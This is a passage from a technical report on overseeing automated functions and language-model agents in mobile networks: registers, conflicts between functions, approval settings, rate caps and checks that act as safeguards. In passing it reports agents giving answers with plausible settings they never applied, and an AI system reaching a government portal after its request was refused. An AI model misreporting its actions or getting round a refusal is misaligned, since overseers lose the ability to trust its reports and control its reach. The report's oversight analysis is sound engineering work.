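Here *C* is the control scope, *I* the impact scope and *T* the target scope. The control scopes overlap because both functions can set the same parameter in cell B, so they could conflict directly. The overlap between the impact and target scopes means they could also conflict indirectly in cell C. The load balancer cannot change anything there, but the phones it pushes out of cell B may arrive with failed handovers.

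The result depends on how precisely the owners fill in the scopes. If the records said only "cells in the north region", every pair of functions there would overlap and the flags would be useless. If the load balancer's owner had left handover failures out of its impact scope, the comparison would miss the problem in cell C.

A register should keep the flag on overlapping functions even if they run at different hours, unless the earlier one reliably restores the old setting. ETSI includes time among the dimensions of a scope, but a setting made at night can still be in force at noon. ETSI also considers two loops more likely to make contradictory changes at different times than at the same moment.

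An overlap is only a possible conflict. In TS 28.567, loops register their scopes with a coordination entity, which marks an overlap as a "potential" conflict if it predicts that trouble is likely, and changes this to "actual" if the results are harmful. One of the specification's example rules is that scopes should not overlap at all. Applied strictly to control scopes, that rule would bar LB-07 and HR-03 from sharing cell B, even if they could use an offset that kept both load and failures acceptable.

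### Keeping the register true

Registers go out of date quickly if they depend on people remembering to update them. Under TS 28.567, an operator can also set conditions, such as a number of alarms, that make the management system create a new loop automatically. The system can send a notice when it creates or deletes a loop, but support for these notices is optional.

A stronger safeguard is to issue credentials only to functions that have a record, and to make the credentials expire unless the owner confirms that the record is still correct. A useful function may then stop because its owner is on holiday, so the operator should warn a second person before the credentials expire.

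#### Scripts that nobody registered

The most useful check is to match the log of configuration changes against the register. For each change, the operator looks up the account used to make it, finds the function assigned to that account, and checks that the changed object and setting fall within that function's control scope.

Suppose a week's log contains 10,000 changes. Registered functions made 9,300 of them, and engineers with work orders made 500. One engineer's login accounts for 196 of the other 200, made in batches of 28 at two o'clock every morning, almost certainly by a script. The remaining four may be manual repairs that somebody forgot to write up.

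The standards support this check. ZSM 009-1 requires a log of loops' actions, and TS 28.567 calls for a history of each parameter's values that identifies the function responsible for each change. This history is meant to cover closed control loops and other automated functions, including self-organising network functions. The history is of little use if several scripts share an account, so each function needs its own.

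Log matching cannot find a function that has not acted yet. A script that raises capacity on New Year's Eve does not appear in a log from June, so engineers still need to search for scheduled tasks and unused write permissions. Some changes may also bypass the log. Engineers can find these by reading the current settings from the equipment and comparing them with the last logged values.

#### Features that arrive with an upgrade

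A software upgrade can switch on a new feature or change how an old one behaves. The operator can save a list of active features and default settings before the upgrade, save another afterwards, and investigate every difference. Release notes can help identify changes but may describe them too vaguely to show their scope.

This comparison will miss a feature that keeps its name and settings but now makes different decisions. The version change is the only sign of this in the record, so the owner should treat the previous test as out of date. Trying the upgrade on a few cells first could let engineers see the difference in the measurements.

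#### Effects wider than the declared scope

ETSI illustrates this failure with a loop that changes cell A and is expected to affect only cells A to D, but also affects E and F. Such errors are hard to avoid with some settings. ETSI notes that when a function changes a cell's transmit power, nobody can list in advance every neighbouring cell that the change will affect.

The log shows changes outside the control scope but not effects outside the impact scope, because the function has changed nothing in cells E and F. To find those effects, the operator has to compare measurements from E and F after each change in cell A with measurements from similar periods when cell A did not change. The timescale field helps the operator choose the period. According to ETSI, load balancing shows its effect in a few seconds, while a handover decision can take several minutes.

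TS 28.567 also describes a procedure in which a loop announces its action and the affected loops report how it changed their results. This works only if the announcement reaches all the affected loops. If the operator sends it only to loops in the declared impact scope, the loops in cells E and F won't receive it and so won't report.

The designers of the energy-saving function that switched off a carrier might list power consumption as its only effect. The register would then show no overlap with the function that protects throughput in the same cell. Someone other than the designer should therefore review the impact scope, preferably an engineer responsible for the neighbouring functions.

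### What operators have made public

There is little public evidence of how operators keep such registers. No operator appears to have published a count of all its automated functions or the share of its configuration changes that it can trace to them.

The closest examples cover only part of the work of listing every automated function and what it can change. AT&T's move from four management platforms to one gives it fewer places to search for automated functions, but a single platform can still miss scripts and features inside the equipment. Deutsche Telekom has RAN Guardian log its own actions, but that log covers only one function.

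The standard for the loop object is also new, published in October 2025. A month later, Nokia was still proposing a table of the commands for creating, changing and deleting loops and their scopes, in 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS28.567 Small corrections* (2025). The proposal marks the radio access network and the core as the areas it affects. For routers and cloud platforms, an operator would have to extend the record or build on ZSM 009-1, which applies across management domains.

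## Deciding what each function may do without approval

The register entry for LB-07 shows that this load balancer carries out its decisions without approval. Someone at the operator chose that setting and could have required approval instead. Approval takes engineers' time and can delay a useful change, but without it an error can spread until someone notices.

### Four settings for one function

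| Setting | What the function does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends a change | Decide, and make the change themselves |
| Acts after approval | Prepares a change and waits | Approve or reject each change |
| Acts within limits | Makes changes inside limits that people have set | Watch the results and step in if necessary |
| Acts alone | Makes changes, still within its permissions | Review its record from time to time |

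Engineers use "human in the loop" when a person approves each change and "human on the loop" when a person supervises a running function. The mode field in 3GPP's loop object has values for advising and acting, but none for waiting for approval. An operator can add that wait by putting a pause point between the decision and its execution.

A function can have different settings for different actions. LB-07 could change a handover offset by up to 1 dB without approval but need approval for any larger change.

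The standards give little help in deciding what a function may do without approval. Autonomous network levels do not record which actions need approval. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (2023) includes in its scope ways to "set and evaluate levels of oversight, autonomy, and operational confidence", but it defines no scale for any of them. It mainly offers a method for measuring whether a function's actions work, which an operator needs before giving the function more freedom.

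In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange's Philippe Ensarguet describes software that first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries, and eventually orchestrates work across domains. Ensarguet says operators must earn trust and prove business value at each step, rather than treat autonomy as the goal. Extending the software to more domains widens what it can affect but does not require people to supervise it less closely. An operator could let an agent work across the radio and core networks and still require human approval for every change it proposes.

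### Criteria for choosing a setting

Six properties of a function bear on the choice:

- **Reach** is the number of cells, routers, services or customers it can affect before someone stops it.
- **Reversibility** is how quickly and completely the operator can undo its changes.
- **Speed** is how soon an action has to take effect to be useful.
- **Service criticality** is what customers lose if the function makes a mistake, with emergency calls at the top.
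- **Predictability** is how well an engineer can tell in advance what it will do.
- **Coupling** is how strongly its changes affect the work of other functions.

Some of these resemble measures that the German test laboratory i14y Lab has proposed for ranking conflicts. Wadud and colleagues list the laboratory's measures as severity, reach and "vulnerability creation", and note that it has not implemented the process it describes.

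The table applies the criteria to three invented functions: an xApp that divides a cell's resource blocks among slices, an rApp that switches off spare carriers at night, and a language-model agent that edits the configuration of routers in the transport network.

| Criterion | Resource-block xApp | Energy-saving rApp | Router agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One cell | 500 cells | Every site behind a router |
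| Reversibility | The next decision replaces the last one | Minutes to switch a carrier back on | A bad change can cut off remote access to the router |
| Speed | 100 milliseconds | About an hour | Minutes to hours |
| Service criticality | Speed of some services | Capacity, with one carrier left on | All traffic, including emergency calls |
| Predictability | Fixed formula | Fixed threshold, uncertain demand | The same request can produce different commands |
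| Coupling | Functions that share the cell | Load balancing and quality functions | Everything that uses the links |
| Suitable setting | Acts alone | Acts within limits | Acts after approval |

Adding up scores for the six criteria would be a mistake because a high total can hide a serious weakness, just as an average autonomy level can hide a weak task. The router agent, for example, could score well on speed and still disconnect a region. One serious weakness should be enough to require approval or a tighter limit.

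Speed also differs from the other criteria because it can rule out approval without making a function safe. The xApp has to act without approval because nobody can approve a decision every 100 milliseconds, and it is safe to let it do so because its actions have a small reach and can be reversed quickly. If a function were too fast for approval and too dangerous to run without it, the operator would have to narrow what it can change or leave it switched off.

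For slower functions, the operator can work out whether there is time for approval. ETSI's report recommends that a loop record how long each of its actions takes to have an effect and choose only actions that will work before customers notice the problem. Suppose a cell will become noticeably slow in ten minutes and the remedy takes four minutes to work. An engineer then has six minutes to find the proposal, read it and answer. That may be enough when a full team is on duty, but not when one person is covering the night shift.

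### How far an error can spread

Reach depends on how many cells the function changes per hour, how long it runs before someone stops it, and how many users each cell serves. Suppose a faulty function changes 200 cells an hour, each with 400 users, and engineers notice and stop it after half an hour:

200 × 0.5 × 400 = 40,000 users

With a cap of 10 cells an hour, the same fault reaches five cells and 2,000 users. To get the same result without a cap, the engineers would have to stop the function within 90 seconds, which is impossible if their measurements arrive every 15 minutes.

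The time has to include noticing the fault, finding the function and stopping it. If engineers notice the fault after half an hour but need another 15 minutes to find and lock the function, the uncapped total rises to 60,000 users and the capped total to 3,000.

The calculation also assumes that the harm stays in the cells that the function changed, but antenna tilt and transmit power affect neighbouring cells too. If each of the 100 changed cells has six neighbours and none of these neighbourhoods overlap, the fault could expose 280,000 users. Real neighbourhoods overlap, so the true number would be lower, and many exposed users might notice nothing.

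A low cap also delays useful changes. Retuning 2,000 cells takes ten hours at 200 cells an hour and more than eight days at 10. An operator can start a retuning job at 10 cells an hour and raise the cap once measurements from the first cells look good. This works poorly for a load balancer at rush hour, because if 60 cells fill up at once, a cap of 10 leaves 50 of them unadjusted for the first hour.

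### The cost of asking

Now suppose that an operator runs 300 functions, that each proposes four actions a day, and that an engineer needs three minutes to review each one:

300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours of review a day

At three minutes per proposal, review would take seven or eight people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, each judging 160 proposals per shift. If one proposal in a hundred were harmful, a reviewer would see one or two harmful ones per shift among more than 150 good ones, and would find it hard to stay alert. Three minutes is enough to check that a value looks reasonable, but probably not to find out what other functions are doing in the same cell.

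Proposals can also become outdated while they await approval. A load balancer may recommend an offset at 8:40 for traffic that has moved elsewhere by the time someone approves the change at 9:20. An approval should therefore expire after a set time, and the function should check its measurements again before acting.

Reviewers can check each action more carefully if the operator sends them fewer. Suppose limits allow 95% of the 1,200 daily actions to proceed without review. Reviewers could then spend 15 minutes on each of the remaining 60, for a total of 15 hours, a quarter of the original time. The limits would have to prevent most of the errors that a reviewer would have caught in the other 1,140.

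### Limits that replace case-by-case approval

#### Allowed ranges

The simplest limit is an allowed range for each control parameter, such as −4 to 0 dB for LB-07's handover offset. The check that enforces this range should run outside the function, in the management platform or at the interface to the equipment, so that a fault in the function cannot disable it.

When a function requests a value outside the range, the check can reject the request or apply the nearest allowed value. The function needs to receive the value the platform applied, or it will calculate its next step from the wrong starting point. Jawad and colleagues' Safety Copilot, which Wadud and colleagues describe, can also reverse an unsafe action or substitute a fallback. It checks current limits, the network's predicted next state and constraints that apply over a period. Its evaluation used simulation and a single controller.

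Ranges matter especially for functions that learn by trial and error. ETSI describes an exploration mode for loops that lack the knowledge to choose an action, and warns that random choices may be unsuitable where the business depends on the service. It proposes using engineers' knowledge to keep the trials within a safe range.

The result can be poor even when every value is within its range. For example, if a load balancer sets 50 neighbouring cells to −4 dB at once, each setting passes the range check.

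#### Rate caps

A cap on the number of cells a function may change per hour limits how much of the network it can affect. A separate limit on changes to the same cell prevents the function from moving a setting back and forth. This can be done with a dwell time, the minimum period a setting must stay in place, or a deadband, a range of small deviations to which the function does not respond. With a target load of 80% and a deadband of five points either way, a load balancer would leave a cell alone at 83% and act at 86%.

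AURA, a research system in Wadud and colleagues' survey, applies dwell times, deadbands and fixed feasibility rules to rApps. Its settings converged in a test with OpenAirInterface, an open-source implementation of the mobile network, but the test covered only a limited case of functions sharing resources.

#### Protected sites and hours

An operator can bar a function from certain cells, such as those serving a hospital or an emergency call centre. The bar also has to cover neighbouring cells whose settings affect the site.

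An operator that forbids changes during protected hours should also specify the settings it wants when those hours begin. Suppose it forbids changes around a stadium from 18:00, and the energy-saving function switches off a carrier at 17:50. The ban would then keep the carrier off during the match.

Fixed lists and calendars will miss some events. CAMINO, another system in the survey by Wadud and colleagues, accepts or rejects proposed changes based on the weather, traffic, events and the operator's intent. Its evaluation used historical data from 800 4G cells, and it has not been tried on a live network.

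#### Expiry of authority

Permission to act without approval should expire, as a function's credentials do. The function can then go back to recommending actions, so the operator still gets its analysis while the owner decides whether to renew the permission. A new software version should end the permission early.

Temporary permissions suit unusual work. During a fault, an operator might let an agent change three named routers for two hours. If the permission did not expire, the agent could still change those routers months later.

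### Promotion and demotion on measured performance

ETSI's report distinguishes an action's *efficiency*, which describes whether the function completed it on its intended targets, from its *impact*, which describes whether it solved the problem. In ETSI's example, a loop moves phones from a crowded 4G layer to 5G. If it tries to move 50 phones and ten fail to switch because they have poor 5G coverage, the efficiency is 80%. The impact is high if the 4G congestion clears, but low if it persists or if the phones that moved degrade 5G.

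An operator that promoted functions based on efficiency alone would promote this loop for moving phones, even if the congestion just moved with them. The impact measure is better because it counts new problems as well as the original one. To use it, the operator has to collect measurements that the function itself may not need.

Results from the advisory stage can make a function look better than it is, because engineers reject its worst proposals before they take effect. The operator should record each rejected proposal and why engineers rejected it, and count the rejections against the function.

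The number of actions matters too. If a function has taken *n* independent actions and none was harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that its true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. A function that acts four times a day takes 120 actions in a month, so a month without harm rules out only rates above about 2.5%, or one harmful action in 40. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions without harm, or more than two years.

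Combining the knowledge of loops that run the same logic in different places, as ETSI suggests, can shorten the wait. Together, 25 such loops would reach 3,000 actions in a month. The pooled record would still give little evidence of how the loops behave in conditions that none of them met, such as a festival or a storm. A load balancer could therefore be allowed to act alone on ordinary weekdays but still need supervision during large events.

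Operators should need much less evidence to withdraw a function's permission to act alone than to grant it. An operator might require 3,000 actions without harm before granting permission, then require approval again after two harmful actions in a week. Unfamiliar conditions are another reason to require approval again. ETSI describes loops that compare incoming data with the data used to train their models, or check a model's confidence score, and then switch to another model or request more measurements. Operators could use the same checks to refer decisions to an engineer. They should test confidence scores before relying on them, since a model can give a wrong output a high score.

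ETSI also recommends that future standards specify an escalation or fallback mechanism for abnormal conditions. Until they do, each operator has to decide what a demoted function does with unfinished work and who receives its proposals. Emergency stops need separate arrangements.

### What a language-model agent should be allowed to do

Machado, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *ORION*, tested a system that turns written requests for network slices into radio settings. An operator might ask for a slice for video journalists and give a minimum speed. A language model reads the request, calls a booking tool and fills in its fields. It then labels the slice as mobile broadband, low-latency communication or a service for large numbers of simple devices. Ordinary code does the rest. An rApp turns the fields into a policy, and an xApp calculates the share of resource blocks:

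share = requested throughput ÷ maximum cell capacity × 100, rounded up to a whole percentage

A request for 150 megabits per second in a cell with a capacity of 600 would get 25% of the blocks.

This design gives the model very little authority. The model cannot write its own radio commands. The tool server keeps the passwords for the network's controllers and rejects requests with missing fields or values outside the permitted bounds. The simulated base station separately rejects allocations that exceed its capacity.

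Wadud and colleagues gave 100 requests to eight model configurations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced a policy every time, and GPT-5 Nano did so for 97. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen3 models succeeded on only 3% to 17%, because they failed to call the tool or broke its rules for filling in fields. The researchers conclude that unreliable tool use was the main problem, more than misunderstanding the request. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, so the kinds of error are more informative than the rates.

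Some of those errors would matter to an overseer. The Gemini models sent duplicate booking calls for a single request, which could use up capacity if the network accepted them all. Some answers contained plausible settings even though the model had never called the tool, so an engineer who read only the answer would think the change had gone through. The audit record therefore has to come from the tool and the network, with the model's own account kept alongside it.

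Format checks do not catch a valid request with the wrong meaning. GPT-5 produced a policy for all 100 requests but chose the right service label for 96% of them. The label guides how the base station schedules traffic, so a wrong one could put a factory robot on a schedule meant for video. An engineer could catch the error by comparing the original request with the resulting policy.

ORION's timings show where that review could fit. Wadud and colleagues report that translating a request took about 9 seconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds to pass the policy to the near-real-time controller and 0.7 milliseconds to process the radio control message. The language model is too slow to make decisions in a fast radio loop, but it can set goals for software that does. A three-minute review would take 20 times as long as the translation, but that delay is acceptable for a slice that a customer has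 booked for tomorrow. These results come from an emulated base station, and the prototype did not resolve conflicts between requests, so they do not show how an agent would perform on a live network with other functions acting at the same time.

### The 2026 debate on trusting agents

Most operators were still piloting agents in the first half of 2026, according to Okeleke's *Agentic AI in telecoms* (2026), a report by the consultancy Analysys Mason. In November, Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) described agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and presented independent decisions as a longer-term ambition. Deutsche Telekom's agents already make most decisions themselves.

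In August 2026, the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an operator-led industry body, set out its position in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*. It envisages agents that handle routine and complex faults within policy limits set by people, who deal with the exceptions. In its fault-management example, an agent makes a repair automatically or involves a person, depending on the risk. The agent should not be the only judge of that risk, because an error in its diagnosis could also make a dangerous repair look routine.

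NGMN considers human decisions a source of delay in current fault management, but it also wants people to approve or watch high-risk steps. These positions are compatible if operators require approval for only a few actions. However, NGMN says that many of the screens and controls people would need to give agents goals, approve their decisions or intervene do not exist yet. An operator that promises human approval before building these tools would be relying on staff to piece together each decision from logs.

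TM Forum called on operators in September to limit agents' authority and verify their actions, according to Daws's *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (2026). Its members have demonstrated several ways to do this. In one, described in TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent you cannot scale autonomy*, identity checks keep unauthorised agents out, and permissions restrict what approved agents can do. In another, described in TM Forum's *If you can't prove it you can't sell it*, AI proposes changes to access rules, the system tests each proposal in a dry run, and a person approves the high-risk ones before they take effect. Human approval is useful here because an agent that could rewrite access rules unchecked could widen its own authority.

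Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its boundaries. He cites an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was refused. That case is a reason to enforce limits in software the agent cannot change, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. It is harder to prove why an agent acted than what it did. An operator can log every command and compare it with the agent's permissions, but the agent's explanation is another output of the same model.

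Orange's approach and TM Forum's are simplest to combine when the agent's early actions are easy to undo. The operator can then collect evidence from real actions without exposing many customers. NGMN offers a way to arrange this in the radio network, where it expects agents to use existing rApps and controllers as "precision tools" with a limited scope. An agent might send LB-07 a lower load target for cell A, and the load balancer would still keep its offset between −4 and 0 dB. The rate cap must also apply to the agent, because an agent that sends small requests to 100 load balancers can change as many cells as one function with no cap.

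## Finding which functions affect one another

Permissions, allowed ranges and rate caps apply to one function at a time, so two functions can each stay within their limits and still reverse each other's changes. The load balancer LB-07 and the handover function HR-03 from the register could do this in cell B, where both can set the handover offset.

### Two functions and one handover offset

Suppose cell B is 90% full at 17:00 and its offset is −1 dB. LB-07 has to keep load below 80%, so it lowers the offset to −3 dB. Phones now leave the cell earlier, and load falls to 78%. But some of them move before the neighbouring cell's signal is strong enough, so handover failures rise from 1% to 4%. HR-03 has to keep failures below 2%, so at 17:05 it raises the offset back to −1 dB. Failures fall back to 1%, but the cell fills up again.

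At 17:15 LB-07 measures the load at 90% and lowers the offset to −3 dB again. According to Wadud and colleagues, such conflicts persist because the overwritten function does not get the improvement it was designed to produce and repeats the change in its next cycle.

If each function acts every 15 minutes, the log will show eight changes an hour, all within the allowed range. Customers in cell B will repeatedly get five minutes of failed handovers followed by ten minutes of congestion.

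### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. To define them, let *P*(*a*) be the parameters that function *a* can set and *K*(*a*) the KPIs it is meant to keep on target. Let *E* be the operator's list of known links, where the entry (*p*, *k*) means that parameter *p* affects KPI *k*.

- **Direct:** functions *a* and *b* request different values, on the same object, for a parameter that is in both *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*).
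- **Indirect:** *a* changes *p* and *b* changes a different parameter *q*, and *E* contains both (*p*, *k*) and (*q*, *k*) for the same KPI.
- **Implicit:** *a* changes *p* and this harms a KPI *k* in *K*(*b*), but (*p*, *k*) is missing from *E*.

LB-07 and HR-03 conflict directly in cell B because both change the offset. The conflict would be indirect if HR-03 could change only the time-to-trigger, which is how long a neighbouring cell must stay stronger before a phone moves to it. LB-07 would then lower the offset while HR-03 lengthened the time-to-trigger, and engineers know that both settings affect handover failures.

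*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* gives an example of an implicit conflict. A load balancer moves phones out of a crowded cell while an energy-saving function lowers the transmit power of the cells they are moving to. The phones get a weak signal from their new cells, and more handovers fail.

Indirect and implicit conflicts can be physically identical, since they differ only in whether someone had already recorded the link. For example, Wadud and colleagues classify the conflict caused by the energy-saving function that switched off a carrier as implicit. If the operator then records that removing a carrier lowers throughput, the next such conflict will be indirect.

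Researchers also use the labels differently. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran a real 5G cell with five phones and three slices. One xApp moved capacity between the slices but gave none of them more than 39% of the cell. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each slice. Each guarantee was therefore larger than its slice, and the three together came to 120% of the cell.

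In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 direct conflicts, where a guarantee exceeded its slice's share, and 49 indirect ones, where the guarantees together exceeded the whole cell. It also logged 11 "implicit" conflicts, where a slice's target changed at least four times within a set period, though under the O-RAN definitions any type of conflict could produce such changes. The detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds but counted later ones, so the two larger counts mostly reflect the length of the run. The experiment shows that contradictory instructions can reach real equipment, but not how common each type of conflict is.

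### Conflicts of timing

A temporal conflict occurs when a function acts before the network has settled after an earlier change. Wadud and colleagues treat temporal conflict as a condition that can accompany any of the three types.

Suppose HR-03's failure figure covers the previous 15 minutes. A reading at 17:15 includes five minutes of failures at −3 dB, even though the offset has been −1 dB since 17:05. HR-03 could then raise the offset further because of failures that occurred before its last change, even if that change fixed the problem.

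Differences in speed make it harder to find which functions affect one another. An xApp that acts every second can change a parameter 3,600 times between two hourly decisions by an rApp. The rApp then measures the average effect of 3,600 settings made by the xApp.

Delayed or reordered control messages can produce symptoms similar to those of a conflict between functions. Wadud and colleagues class these as signalling faults, and the remedy is to repair message delivery. An operator that mistook such a fault for a conflict might restrict two functions that work well together.

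### Conflicts within and between controllers

Most research concerns functions on the same controller, such as two xApps on one near-real-time RIC. This is the easiest case because the platform receives the requests from both and can compare them.

Functions on different controllers can also conflict. Suppose one controller manages cell B and another manages the adjacent cell C. LB-07 moves phones from B to C, where a function on the other controller is trying to reduce load. Neither controller receives the requests from both functions. Wadud and colleagues expect these conflicts where operators share spectrum or use equipment run by a neutral host, a company whose sites serve several operators. They found no O-RAN specification for resolving them, so operators have to rely on general management interfaces or separate agreements.

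Conflicts between control layers involve functions that act on the same resources at different speeds. For example, an xApp may reserve resource blocks for one slice, and a few milliseconds later a dApp inside the base station may assign them to another. The survey found little research on such conflicts. To find them, an operator has to combine records from the management platform, the controllers and the base stations, which may come from three different suppliers.

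### Building a dependency map

Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN*, describe a map in the form of a graph. Its nodes are functions, parameters and KPIs. An edge joins a function to each parameter it sets, a parameter to each KPI it affects, and a KPI to each function that uses it to make decisions. A small part of the map for cell B might look like this:

| Function | Parameter it sets | KPIs the parameter affects | KPI the function uses |
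|---|---|---|---|
| LB-07 | Handover offset | Load, handover failures | Load |
| HR-03 | Handover offset | Load, handover failures | Handover failures |
| Coverage function | Antenna tilt | Load, handover failures, coverage | Coverage |

Software can search the graph for possible conflicts. LB-07 and HR-03 lead to the same parameter, the handover offset, so they could conflict directly. Antenna tilt leads to the same KPIs as the handover offset, so the coverage function could conflict indirectly with both LB-07 and HR-03.

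The edges to and from functions are the easiest to find. An Open RAN application has to request access to each parameter and KPI, and the controller records these subscriptions. For other functions, the operator can use the control and measurement scopes in its register.

The edges between parameters and KPIs are much harder to establish. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* estimates that a modern base station has more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell. With 100 KPIs, that makes 200,000 possible edges, and some may appear only in certain traffic or weather.

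#### Parameter groups set by experts

Engineers can fill in the edges they already know. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) proposes a system that detects all three types of conflict between xApps. It detects indirect conflicts using groups of parameters that affect the same part of the network's behaviour. Antenna tilt and the handover offset belong in one group because both move the boundary at which phones change cells. Before the controller applies a new tilt, it can check whether another xApp's request involves a parameter in the same group.

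An engineer can read such a group and dispute it, and the check can prevent harm because it runs before the change. However, someone has to know what every parameter does, and Wadud and colleagues point out that operators may lack this knowledge for closed-source applications from independent developers. A group also does not record how strong an effect is, so the check flags a tilt change too small to matter just as it flags a large one. The researchers tested their checks for direct and indirect conflicts in simulation but did not test the detector for implicit conflicts.

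#### Links learned from data

Software can also estimate the edges from past settings and measurements. In the method of Santos and colleagues, the software scores how strongly each parameter is related to each KPI, selects the scores high enough to count as edges, and then searches the resulting graph for conflicts.

Their own method uses two small neural networks to score each parameter against each KPI. One network turns each parameter's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each KPI. The score is high if the two lists point in similar directions. After training, the software compares parameters with each other and KPIs with each other in the same way, because an implicit conflict can pass through a chain of several links.

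The cut-off matters as much as the scoring. Suppose the offset scores 0.9 with load and 0.6 with handover failures, while tilt scores 0.4 with handover failures. A cut-off of 0.5 would delete the edge from tilt to failures and hide the coverage function's conflict with HR-03. A cut-off of 0.1 might leave almost everything on the map connected. Earlier methods used cut-offs that researchers picked by hand, while Santos and colleagues derive theirs from the data.

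The evidence for learned maps comes largely from artificial data. Santos and colleagues tested their method on random numbers generated from a known conflict model and, according to the survey, trained it on the correct links. An earlier paper, *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2024), also used synthetic data, with a graph neural network. The network learned only the edges between parameters and KPIs, and the rest came from subscription records.

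*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* generated conflicts among 5 to 50 artificial xApps and added a simulated network based on the layout of Dublin. Its software classified conflicts with near-perfect accuracy and was 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules. The results are useful to an operator that already has a good map of which functions affect one another and needs quick answers, but they do not show that software can discover an unknown link from an operator's own measurements.

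The researchers used artificial data for practical reasons. Most xApps are closed-source, so a laboratory would have to write its own. Even when several run together, they may not produce every type of conflict, and operators will not let researchers provoke failures on a live network. Real measurements also lack reliable labels, since a surge in traffic can change a KPI much as a badly timed function can.

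A learned edge may not be a real effect. Every evening, demand rises, LB-07 lowers its offsets and video speeds drop. The link between the offsets and the speeds will score highly even if demand alone slows the video. Wadud and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate cause and effect rather than similarity, but its researchers did not report how accurately it detects conflicts between xApps under realistic conditions.

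An operator can get better evidence by changing one parameter in a few cells and leaving it unchanged in similar ones. Nobody could test all 200,000 possible edges this way, but engineers could use learned scores to help choose the few hundred most worth testing.

### When two functions can share a parameter

An edge on the map shows that two functions could conflict, but some functions can share a parameter without trouble. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether they can in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*. The test covers functions that act only when a KPI leaves its acceptable range, a target plus or minus a tolerance.

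Suppose two xApps both set the number of resource blocks in a cell and monitor its throughput. A throughput xApp has a target of 33 megabits per second and a tolerance of 10, so its acceptable range is 23 to 43. An energy-saving xApp has a target of 23 and the same tolerance, so its range is 13 to 33. The ranges overlap from 23 to 33, and neither xApp will act while throughput stays there.

In general, functions are compatible if, for every KPI, the highest of their lower limits is no greater than the lowest of their upper limits. For two functions with targets *r*₁ and *r*₂ and tolerances *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, this means:

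|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ *δ*₁ + *δ*₂

Zolghadr and colleagues simulated these two xApps in a single 4G cell, each with a tolerance of 10 megabits per second, and moved their targets apart. They measured how far throughput fell outside the acceptable ranges, as a percentage of the limit it crossed. The average was below 0.2% with targets up to 17 megabits per second apart. At separations between 18 and 20, the ranges still overlapped, but the average rose to about 5.8%. The cell could use only six different numbers of resource blocks, and none of them produced a throughput inside the narrow overlap.

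Sharing also depends on demand. In another run, the shared range was 37 to 52 megabits per second, but with 30 or fewer phones requesting one megabit each, no setting could produce enough traffic to reach it. With 50 phones, the average violation was about 0.2% under sharing, compared with 4% when a priority rule suppressed one of the xApps. The experiment supports letting compatible functions share a parameter, provided the operator checks that the network can reach the shared range.

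The test does not work for LB-07 and HR-03 because it compares only KPIs that both functions monitor. LB-07 monitors load and HR-03 monitors handover failures, so they would pass automatically and both would keep changing the offset.

The measurements from cell B show why that would be wrong. At an offset of −1 dB, load was 90% and failures were 1%. At −3 dB, load was 78% and failures were 4%. If both change linearly between those offsets, LB-07's target requires an offset of about −2.7 dB or lower, and HR-03's requires about −1.7 dB or higher. No offset meets both targets, so someone will have to relax one of them. To detect this conflict, the operator has to convert each target into a range of offsets, which requires knowing how both KPIs respond to the offset in that cell. Zolghadr and colleagues plan to add a network model of these responses in future work.

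### Loops that settle alone and diverge together

Functions can also fail together when a setting exists that would satisfy all of them. The following example is illustrative.

Two loops each measure an error, the gap between a KPI and its target. In every cycle, each loop makes a change meant to remove a fraction *g* of its own error. The change also moves the other loop's error, by *c* times as much. Both loops act at the same moment, using measurements from before either change:

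new *e*₁ = *e*₁ − *g* × *e*₁ − *g* × *c* × *e*₂

new *e*₂ = *e*₂ − *g* × *e*₂ − *g* × *c* × *e*₁

With *g* = 1.2, a loop working alone overshoots slightly. Each cycle multiplies its error by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the error changes sign and quickly shrinks. If *c* = 0.8 and both loops start with the same error, each cycle multiplies it by 1 − *g*(1 + *c*) = 1 − 1.2 × 1.8 = −1.16. The error changes sign and grows because each loop corrects its full error without allowing for the other's correction.

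| Cycle | One loop alone, *g* = 1.2 | Two loops, *g* = 1.2, *c* = 0.8 | Two loops, *g* = 0.8, *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −11.6 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −15.6 | −0.9 |

Lowering *g* to 0.8 restores stability but can make correction slow. If the two errors start in opposite directions, each loop's correction partly cancels the other's, and the errors shrink by only 16% per cycle. Taking turns, with each loop measuring again after the other's change, would also restore stability, even with *g* at 1.2. Errors of 10 would then fall below 1 once each loop had acted three times.

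With *n* loops that all affect one another equally, and *c* between 0 and 1, the errors die out if:

*g*(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) < 2

With *g* = 1 and a weak coupling of *c* = 0.1, the left side is 1.9 for ten loops, and they settle. For eleven it is exactly 2, and the errors keep swinging without growing. For twelve it is 2.1, and the errors grow. An operator could therefore add functions one at a time, see no serious trouble with the first ten, and lose stability with the twelfth, even though it is the same as the others.

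#### The general condition

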